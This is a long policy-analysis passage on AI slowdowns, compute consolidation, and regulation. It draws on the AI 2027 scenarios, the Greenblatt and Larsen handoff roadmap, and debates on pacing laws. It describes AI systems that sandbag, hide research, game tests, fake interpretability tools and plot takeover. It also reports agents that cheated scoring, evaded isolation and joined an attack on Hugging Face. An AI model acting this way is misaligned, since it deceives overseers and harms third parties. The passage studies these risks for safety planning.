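The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work, including work by contractors, but not from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, the administration opposed the request. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case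 Next?*, 2026).

Both sides can appeal to legitimacy. The Pentagon can say that an elected government should decide how its military uses the tools it buys. Anthropic can say that if software replaces soldiers, a developer's refusal may be one of the few remaining checks on that government.

The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage safeguards against coups. The majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as support for excluding the company. A model's refusal to help with a coup, even on a president's orders, is a restriction of the same kind. A court might treat it differently, since the Pentagon claimed only a right to lawful uses, but a developer could no longer be sure that it would.

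A government could instead take ownership. Ackerman wants nationalisation because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution prompts similar calls for central control. Government ownership also has some support on the right. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans who had called Democrats socialists and were now giving the government stakes in private companies.

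It would be easier for the government to partner with a lab than to compel or own one. One LessWrong reader imagined a federal agent who visits a lab, says the government only wants to understand how the lab makes important decisions, and promises no trouble as long as the government is kept informed. The lab would remain private in name, and the public might not know who was in charge. The partnership would also combine the strongest AI with the state's legal and military power, which is one of Hadshar and Davidson's main reasons for fearing a coup under a single project.

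State control could also prevent the slowdown that consolidation was meant to achieve. Trump opposes a slowdown and has written that only China is happy about the idea. Suppose a lab has an 80% chance of slowing down, officials have a 20% chance, and there is an even chance that officials take control first. The chance of a slowdown then falls from 80% to 50%. A lab can't choose who will be in office when it becomes dominant, though another administration might be more cautious. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, wants the United States to negotiate a freeze with China.

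A government could also limit a lab's power without running it. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares, which would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety is threatened. A lab that accepted such a veto early would have outside oversight and might be less likely to face a takeover later. But officials could use the veto to demand things unrelated to safety. If they wanted to use Claude for surveillance, they could threaten to block Anthropic's next model until the company agreed.

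## How a slowdown won this way could still end in misaligned superintelligence

Suppose the first four premises hold. A careful lab has most of the compute, its rivals are months behind, and its leaders stop. They could still lose control of what they build next. A few months of work may not solve the alignment problem, or may produce a solution that only seems to work.

The most detailed story about such a pause is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast with two endings that branch from a single decision. Larsen had argued in 2022 for buying time, and in this forecast he and his co-authors had to imagine how people would use that time.

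### Two endings from one vote

The leading lab in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. Together the copies make about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, and OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work. Training rewarded Agent-4 for success at hard tasks, but for honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 now intends to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

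The first clue comes when an older system, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they get *better* at some alignment tasks, as if they had been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes, which look for particular kinds of thought in a model's internal activity, also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. But probes give false alarms, and all the evidence is circumstantial. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

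In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 gives its overseers a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5 means no harm. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, eventually agree to build a joint successor and present the deal to their governments as a peace treaty. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

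In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have mostly worked out how to read the inside of a neural network and to have been hiding the results. OpenBrain shuts it down.

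Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English, which makes it a weaker researcher. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its thoughts and see what is wrong with it. They try one training method after another, and by January 2028 they have an aligned system, Safer-2.

By then OpenBrain has used up its lead over DeepCent, whose systems are now about as capable. Meanwhile the president has used the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The United States has about 70% of the total, but the rest of the American chips are in small clusters, have critical uses, or are too hard to secure.

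The story reverses the order that supporters of compute consolidation have in mind. OpenBrain pauses when it has only a two-month lead, and the extra chips help it get back in front afterwards. A superintelligence, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028, only about four months later than in the race ending. Some researchers beg for more time and don't get it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offer both endings as forecasts and recommend neither. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. Then they looked for the most likely way to get from the same vote to a future that humans still control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in the slowdown ending.

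### What had to go right

The better ending needs a lot of luck. Agent-4 is good at scheming but not perfect, so the noise test exposes it. The committee would have voted to carry on if two of its ten members had changed their minds. Agent-4's copies have no story prepared when someone separates them. They have also already done some of the research the humans need.

OpenBrain is also lucky in how people respond. The heads of the rival companies accept token payments and a place in the merged project instead of going to court. Some members of the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world, but none tries to. China considers going to war over the growing gap but does not.

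The greatest piece of luck in the story is that alignment takes only a few months of trial and error once people can read a model's reasoning. Even then, nobody can confirm that Safer-4 is aligned. AI systems write most of its safety case, the argument that it is safe to use, and human researchers disagree about whether to believe it. Safer-4 is aligned in the story, but the researchers could have had much the same evidence about a misaligned system.

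We can use a scenario to find which steps a plan depends on, but not to estimate how likely any of this is. OpenBrain gets half of the world's compute, several times more than any real lab has, but all the questions about whether its systems are safe remain open.

### A plan for a leader with a few months to spare

Greenblatt and Larsen have since written advice for a lab in roughly this position. Their alignment roadmap, which they describe as a very rough draft, accompanies *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The roadmap is for a world without such an agreement. They assume that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months, and that its leaders are willing to stop for several months but lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk to win.

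The plan has four stages:

1. *Prepare.* This stage lasts until AI makes the lab's research labour at least three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job.
2. *Put AI to work on safety.* The lab keeps improving its models while getting as much safety research out of them as it can.
3. *Pause.* The lab stops when its systems are just capable enough to take over its AI research and its safety research, if only it could trust them. It spends most of its lead here.
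4. *Hand off.* The AI systems take charge.

Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems build and oversee later AI systems. In the roadmap, the AIs also take over the lab's strategy, including how to deal with its rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen want the lab to hand off deliberately, as soon as its systems are capable and trustworthy enough. From then on, the AIs would manage the situation better than people could, partly because they work much faster.

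The pause comes late because AI assistants are more useful then, which is one of the reasons Larsen gave in 2022. Greenblatt estimates that safety research runs at about three times its ordinary speed, on average, while AI's boost to capability labour rises from threefold to 15-fold. One of his methods, raising the capability boost to the power of 0.6, gives a safety boost of 1.9 at the start of this period and 5.1 at the end. At the higher figure, a four-month pause would produce about 20 months of ordinary safety research.

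A lab with an unusually long lead could also pause earlier. So could a lab with poor security, if Chinese developers progress mainly by using leaked American models and algorithms. Those developers would slow down whenever the leader did, so the leader would lose almost nothing by going slowly and could match the speed at which China would progress alone. A careful lab therefore has a reason to measure how much its rivals copy from it before it spends heavily to hold them back.

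The lab should not use its whole lead before handing over to its AI systems. Those systems will still have to build safe successors while competitors catch up, and if the lab hands over on the last day of its lead, the systems will be under the same pressure to rush as the humans were. A lab that is six months ahead and reserves two months for its AI systems has four months for its own safety work.

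Greenblatt and Larsen say that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan. A lead of less than a year doesn't provide enough time and labour for anyone to be confident that the systems are safe. The lab will sometimes have to go ahead despite substantial risk because it thinks waiting would be riskier, and it may never know how large the risk was. The two researchers expect real companies to do much worse. They think companies will race past the point at which they should have paused, then keep people nominally in charge of work they no longer understand, so that handoff happens without anyone deciding on it.

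The plan starts from assumptions that favour compute consolidation, with the careful lab already in front and willing to stop. Yet if Greenblatt and Larsen are right, satisfying the first four premises in the form they describe would still leave a misaligned takeover as the most likely single outcome. A lead longer than 12 months would help, but judging by the earlier lead-time calculations, a private lab would find it hard to get one.

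Most alternatives to handoff need more time. One is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. People could then work at the speed of AI without having to trust an AI. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with huge amounts of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. They call it almost hopeless for a company relying on its own lead.

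A lab could instead stop and let its rivals overtake it, put everything it has into safety research, and give the results to whichever company ends up handing off. This would also show governments that the lab was serious. Carlsmith called this strategy dropping out of the race. Greenblatt and Larsen, who call it self-immolation, doubt that any chief executive would agree to it. They admit that rivals might not use the results properly, but warn that this is a convenient thing for a lab to believe.

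The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer reached similar conclusions in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) about what a hypothetical responsible developer should do. He thinks it should advance quickly until AI greatly speeds up its research, and spend most of its safety resources until then on preparation. But he accepts this racing only if the developer is prepared to give up everything it gains by it. The developer could finish by building AI systems more trustworthy than its own safety researchers and letting them take over, by helping to bring about a long coordinated pause, or by destroying itself as a competitor.

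### The odds as one researcher sees them

The roadmap takes its assumptions from a broader scheme in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which sorts possible futures by how much powerful people are willing to do about the danger.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years and a slow, controlled transition |
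| B | The American government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that offers little support | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the main task is to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Both figures are his judgement, and nobody has data that could confirm them. He thinks time and effort matter a lot, since he rates the same technology as about ten times as dangerous when hardly anyone tries to make it safe.

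A lab that outbids its rivals for chips is trying to get the best version of Plan C. If a government transfers the chips to it, as in *AI 2027*, the lab gets something closer to Plan B, provided officials want to use the time for safety. Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on improving Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal to both. This supports having a careful lab in front, but it doesn't show that the lab should have most of the world's compute, because its people could prepare for a pause with the compute it already has.

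Other researchers are more hopeful. According to *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, the world has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even with little more effort than people make now. If so, a few extra months might turn a fair chance into a good one. But a good chance could still leave a 10–20% risk of takeover, which the speaker in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* calls "objectively terrible". The speaker admits to having lost sight of this, partly because of arguing so often with people whose estimates were much higher.

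### When the months run out

The simplest way for the slowdown to fail is for work on a problem as hard as alignment to start too late. Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, he also says humans are more likely than not to lose control if the race continues.

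AI assistants can't speed up every part of safety work. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Before the outsiders arrive, OpenBrain has about ten researchers who know the subject well. More chips would let the lab run more copies of Agent-3, which would produce more results for the same few people to check. If safety work can go only as fast as these people can understand and argue about it, a lab with half of the world's compute will do it no faster than a lab with a tenth.

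The best reply is that, under the roadmap, the lab has to align only the first systems that can take over alignment work, which would be at most moderately more capable than people. Those systems would then have to align the superintelligence. The lab may also learn during the pause that its methods don't work. If it can prove this to governments, it might gain the years that Plan A or B would provide, which would be worth far more than the months it started with.

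Some evidence suggests that AI could do a lot of alignment research in a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as automated alignment researchers. They studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. A method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Each copy had its own workspace for experiments and could share its findings with the others on a forum.

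Two human researchers spent seven days adapting the most promising existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The nine copies worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and closed 97% of it at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also closed 94% of the gap on new maths problems and 47% on new coding problems. But when Anthropic tried the method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

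Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak model. Another found it could run code to see whether it worked, although the strong model was supposed to learn to judge the code itself. Anthropic detected these tricks and threw out the results.

This is good evidence that AI can search through ideas very quickly when a computer can score each one. Anthropic chose the problem because it had such a score. Nobody has a score for whether an AI system would stay loyal once people could no longer stop it, and that is the kind of question a lab would have to answer during its pause. Anthropic could also spot a copy that cheated by exploiting a flawed measure, because it knew what a proper solution should look like. On a problem that no human understands, the lab might mistake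 the cheating for a solution.

### A misaligned system that passes its tests

A lab with enough time can still be fooled. Agent-4 recognises OpenBrain's tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work, and it behaves well until they are over. A system could do the same damage without plotting. If training rewards whatever looks good to the people grading it, a model may simply learn to look good.

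More time can even make this worse. Suppose a lab trains one version of a system after another and uses the first one that passes its tests. Each version has a 20% chance of being aligned. Aligned versions pass 95% of the time, and misaligned ones pass 20%.

| Share of misaligned versions that pass | Versions the lab has time to try | Uses an aligned system | Uses a misaligned system | Uses nothing |
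|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| 20% | 5 | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| 2% | 5 | 63% | 5% | 32% |

With five times as many attempts, the lab is much more likely to end up with an aligned system, but it is also more than twice as likely to end up with a misaligned one that it trusts. Better tests remove most of this danger, so a lab should spend much of its pause improving them, and it must be willing to finish the pause with no system it can use. The numbers also make retraining look better than it is, because they assume that each version is a fresh attempt. If the lab keeps correcting the same model until it passes, it may mainly be teaching the model how to pass the tests.

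Researchers can estimate how often misaligned models pass safety tests by training models to have bad goals, hiding this from the testers, and counting how often the testers detect the bad goals. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap depends heavily on such experiments. The results are useful only if the planted flaws resemble those that would develop naturally. A real schemer might be harder to catch than a model trained to imitate one.

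Reading a model's reasoning is another way to catch it misbehaving. *AI 2027* mentions a real case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system, partly by reading its reasoning, where it had written "let's hack". In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain succeeds largely because Safer-1 has to think in English.

In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is worrying because it shows that one of the most useful checks on today's systems can weaken as they improve, without anyone deciding to give it up. It doesn't show that Astra was misaligned or hiding anything, since a model might write down less of its reasoning simply because it no longer needs to.

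A leading lab with time to spare could insist on readable reasoning even if this made its systems less capable. A lab only weeks ahead probably wouldn't accept as large a loss of capability as OpenBrain does with Safer-1, so this is one of the clearer ways a longer lead could help.

### Compute that speeds up the wrong research

The chips that a lab gathers to hold back its rivals can also speed up its own capability research. AI 2027 describes a lab, OpenBrain, that in June 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for their experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people working without sleep. Yet algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, because the copies don't have enough compute to test their ideas. Rivals' data centres would give them more compute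 for those experiments.

That seems to be what happens in the slowdown ending after OpenBrain receives the transferred compute in November 2027. By February, Safer-3 is speeding up research 200-fold, and Safer-4 follows two months later. The consolidation puts a more careful project back in the lead, but it also helps that project build a superintelligence in about five months.

Safety research probably gains less from extra chips than capability research does. Greenblatt and Larsen expect it to depend more on labour relative to compute. As a rough guide to the difference, doubling the compute for safety in Gan's model raises the rate of safety progress by about 21%, while doubling a developer's compute raises its capability progress by 41% if *a* = 0.5. So a lab that doubled both would fall further behind on safety, even though it had kept its promise to treat the two equally.

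AI also tends to be better suited to capability research than to alignment research, because training makes models good at what people can measure. Capability research has many clear measures, such as whether a program runs or how well a model does on a benchmark, while much of alignment depends on arguments that are hard to check. AI could therefore help humanity build powerful new technologies long before it helps us develop the judgement to handle them.

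A defender of consolidation can answer that a lab decides how its compute is used. If it has really stopped capability work, it can use the chips for safety experiments or to serve customers, and its rivals still won't have them. This is a good answer while the pause lasts, but there could be a compute overhang when capability work resumes. To avoid that, the lab could agree in advance to cap the share of its compute that goes to capability research, and let outsiders check that it keeps to the cap.

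### One lab's blind spot

Researchers at one company may all miss the same flaw. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds by bringing in several dozen, and later hundreds, of outsiders from different schools of thought. It also absorbs much of its competitors' staff. A merger can therefore improve a lab's judgement if the newcomers can overrule the existing staff. A lab that only outbids its rivals for chips doesn't gain the people who might have noticed its mistakes.

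An incident in July 2026 shows how much a leading lab can miss. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another. METR later investigated and found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that preceded OpenAI's August pause. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

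The incident is poor evidence that today's models are secretly waiting for an opportunity to take over. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and they don't seem to have been trying to take over anything. The test also encouraged hacking. A system like Agent-4 would have avoided such a conspicuous attack, since it can achieve its goals by appearing trustworthy until the company lets it design its successor.

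The attack is much better evidence about the lab. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against a real company, and OpenAI didn't discover that they were probably involved until a week after the attack ended, by which time the victim had reported it. If one lab owned most of the world's compute, its agents could do a great deal inside its own data centres without harming anyone who would complain. For example, they might use spare chips for their own experiments or tamper with the training of the next model.

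Evaluators working inside the lab could replace some of these accidental witnesses. But if the lab had no close rivals, the evaluators would have to rely on weaker tools or the lab's own systems to interpret what they saw. In the race ending, OpenBrain's overseers trust a fake tool because Agent-5 built it and they have nothing as good to compare it with.

### Successors that turn out worse

The first AI systems to take over alignment work from humans might be well-meaning and still fail. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone. Its copies more or less try to make Agent-4 follow the company's rules, but they fail for the same reasons humans failed with Agent-3: they can't tell when they have succeeded, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance.

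Greenblatt calls the condition for avoiding this a "basin of good deference". If the first systems are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will build successors that are better on all three counts, and small flaws will shrink over time. Otherwise, each generation may be slightly worse than the one before.

The risk depends very much on whether AIs correct the flaws they inherit. Suppose the AIs go through ten generations, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw. If no flaw is ever corrected, the chance that the tenth generation has one is 40%. If each new generation has a 90% chance of repairing a flaw it inherits, that chance falls to between 5% and 6%. A lab would therefore want to know whether its systems can find their own mistakes, but it could easily neglect this if it tested only whether they behave well today.

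Some of the work requires judgement about questions that philosophers have not settled, such as what it means for a much more intelligent being to respect human wishes. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors accepted that making AI systems philosophically competent enough "may be very difficult and not happen by default". The author called this a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. In the team's preferred future, many people spend years working with AI of about human ability and can make progress on the problem together, but a lab that hands off after a four-month pause does not have those years.

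It might help to hand off to systems that let people correct them. Greenblatt and Larsen's best guess is that the AIs should generally follow instructions from a legitimate authority, such as a political institution, and never try to prevent humans from changing them. People could then undo mistakes they discover later. This protection weakens as the AIs' work becomes harder to understand, because people have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. This arrangement also gives great power to whoever issues the instructions.

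### Rivals who arrive later

Even if one lab fully aligns its superintelligence, another lab can still build a misaligned one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese rival builds a superintelligence with only a fifth of OpenBrain's compute. Its government is losing the race, so it settles for an alignment method that seems good enough, and the resulting system, DeepCent-2, is completely misaligned. OpenBrain's Safer-4 avoids a war by secretly promising DeepCent-2 a share of the resources in space. Humanity survives partly because DeepCent-2 is weaker and willing to make a deal.

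The danger from later rivals depends on how much capability, time or money a developer must give up to make its system safer. If the sacrifice is small, the leader can publish its safety methods and most competitors will use them. But a rival in a hurry will refuse methods that require a large sacrifice, and the leader will then have to stay ahead of that rival while still using them itself.

The gap between Safer-1 and Agent-4 gives a sense of how much compute this could take. Research goes 3.5 times slower with Safer-1 than with Agent-4. Suppose the leader uses Safer-1, while a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute uses an unsafe system as capable as Agent-4. If *a* = 1, the rival moves at 70% of the leader's speed. If *a* = 0.5, the rival is 57% faster than the leader. The two are equally fast when *a* is about 0.78.

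Once AI systems do all the research, *a* may well be close to 1, which would favour the leader. But no private lab is likely to have five times the compute of its strongest rival, and even that would make the leader only modestly faster. If the safe system were six times slower instead of 3.5 times, that much compute would not be enough even if *a* were 1.

The leader's AI systems might find an easier way to make AI safe, which is probably the best outcome a temporary lead could produce. Research the lab finishes before handoff would also help, even if the lab never wins the race, because anyone can copy a method. The leader could also use its systems to help governments inspect data centres and enforce common rules, so that nobody could gain by being careless.

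If neither works, Greenblatt and Larsen see two other ways for the leader to prevent a misaligned superintelligence. It can get so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter, or it can sabotage them, for example by hacking their projects or planting secret loyalties in their models. A lab that had gathered most of the world's compute to gain a few months for safety research could then have no way to keep its rivals from causing the disaster except to take control of them, with or without the authority to do so.

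## Other ways to gain the same time

A lab that slows down alone can use only the time its lead provides. Carlsmith contrasts this with restraint that several developers accept together, through an agreement, a law or a treaty. Shared restraint can outlast any one lab's lead, because none of the developers gains on the others while it holds. But it needs more people's consent, and someone has to detect violations.

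Carlsmith argues for having this option on the grounds that if humanity can survive some futures only by slowing AI development, then people who rule out slowing it are planning to die in those futures. He also considers the dangers of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both dangers at once, a year of delay is worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival if it lowers the risk of losing control of AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares only about people alive today, it has to lower that risk by about 0.75 points.

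Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to pass this test easily, though perhaps not several decades. He therefore doesn't want developers to wait for a formal proof of safety. By the same test, the months of delay that compute consolidation might gain would do very little harm, so the serious objections to consolidation are about power rather than delay.

### Companies that slow down together

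In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did chief scientists and co-founders at several labs. Another 267 of the signatories stayed anonymous.

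The signatories wanted the means to slow down but didn't name a date for doing so. They addressed the government instead of their own employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports their explanation that no lab could ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

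Carlsmith thinks AI development may be less hopeless than that. Take his made-up odds of extinction again, which are 50% if you rush and win, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. Suppose you value survival at 1 in a world you lead, 0.5 in a world your competitor leads, and 0.75 in a shared world. If your competitor goes slowly, going slowly too has a higher expected value (0.68) than rushing (0.5). If your competitor rushes, rushing and winning has a higher expected value (0.5) than letting it win (0.2).

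Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stick to the plan. If a slowdown is holding, nobody wants to be the first to break it. But if everyone assumes that the others will race, everyone races, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

A slowdown also fails if one lab doubts the danger. With the same values, and assuming that going slowly removes four-fifths of the risk from rushing, a lab prefers the slowdown only if it thinks that risk is above about 29%. If each lab values the shared outcome at 0.9, perhaps because the others have promised it a share of the profits, the threshold falls to about 12%. Offering money might therefore bring in labs that no argument about extinction would persuade.

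In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on a common limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the model's perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

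OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The table converts its figures back, assuming that it uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A later model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

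A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, which gets looser every year as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Perplexity falls whether the improvement comes from chips or algorithms, so a limit on it covers both. Perplexity also stays useful longer than most benchmarks, which models master within a few years. Developers can measure it before they know what a model can do, which matters because, as Pachocki says, nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

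Perplexity's greatest weakness is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement.

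The scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured them on its internal code, and labs divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 because it had permission to use OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had published no score when Mowshowitz wrote, possibly because of legal restrictions after its share sale.

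A lab near the limit would want its model to look worse than it was, and without inspectors it could easily cheat. It could leave some code out of the training data, so that the model predicted OpenAI's code badly but did well at other things, or submit an older version for testing. To prevent this, inspectors inside each lab would have to choose the model and run the test themselves.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, so nobody can calculate how much time his proposal would gain. It could gain more than any lab's lead, because the labs would wait for a result rather than for a rival to catch up. But labs that were behind could keep working until they reached the limit too, so several might be level when the labs agreed to lift it, making the race closer than before. Under consolidation, a leader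 that had kept some of its lead would resume in front. Labs that wanted a common limit would therefore need to agree on the next one before they lifted the first.

Compute consolidation would probably make such an agreement harder to reach. Fewer labs would have to sign, but the dominant lab would be giving up the largest lead. It would also have less to fear if the deal collapsed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a slowdown because a rival can speed up again if it cheats, and this threat is weak against a lab whose rivals have lost half their chips.

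### A law for every American lab

Amodei asked for stronger laws as 2026 went on. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares frontier models to aircraft, which a government agency must certify before anyone can fly in them. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block deployment only on these grounds, and the law would guard against political favouritism.

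In September Amodei asked democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of AI together. By then he also wanted evaluators inside every lab, and safety talks with China alongside continued export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expanded this into five principles for a law. The most important change from June is that regulators could also block training and internal use, which matters if a lab uses a dangerous model only to build its successor.

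Diario TI adds that the law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. A developer could cross a threshold only if its safety had improved to match, and a qualified agency would set the thresholds. Like Pachocki, he doesn't suggest specific values for them.

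Common thresholds would at least solve a problem with the separate ones that companies now publish. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that these differ so much that outsiders have trouble comparing them or checking whether a model has crossed one, and warns that this could lead to a race to the bottom.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a lab could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to develop its next frontier models. The lab would lose 10 to 15 days of progress if the new model would have made research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it would have doubled the speed.

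The wait would matter most in a runaway acceleration, because it would cap self-improvement at four to six generations a year. In *AI 2027*, a 90-day wait would have given OpenBrain's staff time to study Agent-4 before it made another 13 years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress.

A lab could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as significant, or by describing capability research as safety research. The agency would need evaluators inside the lab who understood the work well enough to object.

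If the government had the power to block training, it could in principle stop the whole American industry for as long as it liked. If it also wanted to stay ahead of China, it could use only the six to twelve months by which Amodei thinks American labs lead. In the earlier worked example, a leader could gain at most the same amount of time by consolidating compute if Chinese developers kept all their chips. A law could therefore gain about as much time as a very successful campaign to concentrate compute, without putting one company in charge. Amodei would try to protect the lead by keeping export controls and restricting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres.

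Supporters of consolidation can answer that a lab can rent chips without waiting for Congress. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and the accord that he and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, so politicians who slowed the industry could anger investors. A lab that believes superintelligence is two years away may reasonably decide not to rely on a new law. But it could still support one, and Anthropic says it will put substantial money behind its proposals.

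Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would renew the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and a regulator could use them to stop its next model. Concentrating compute in Anthropic would make it dominant without giving anyone the power to stop it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about laws of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise say yes or no to labs without itself controlling powerful AI. Labs could show it their trade secrets in confidence and keep competing. Officials could still abuse the power to say no, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests, but they wouldn't control a superintelligence.

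A law also has no fixed end. The same checks would apply to each new generation of models, so labs wouldn't all resume on the same day. But if a later government repealed the law, there might be a large compute overhang.

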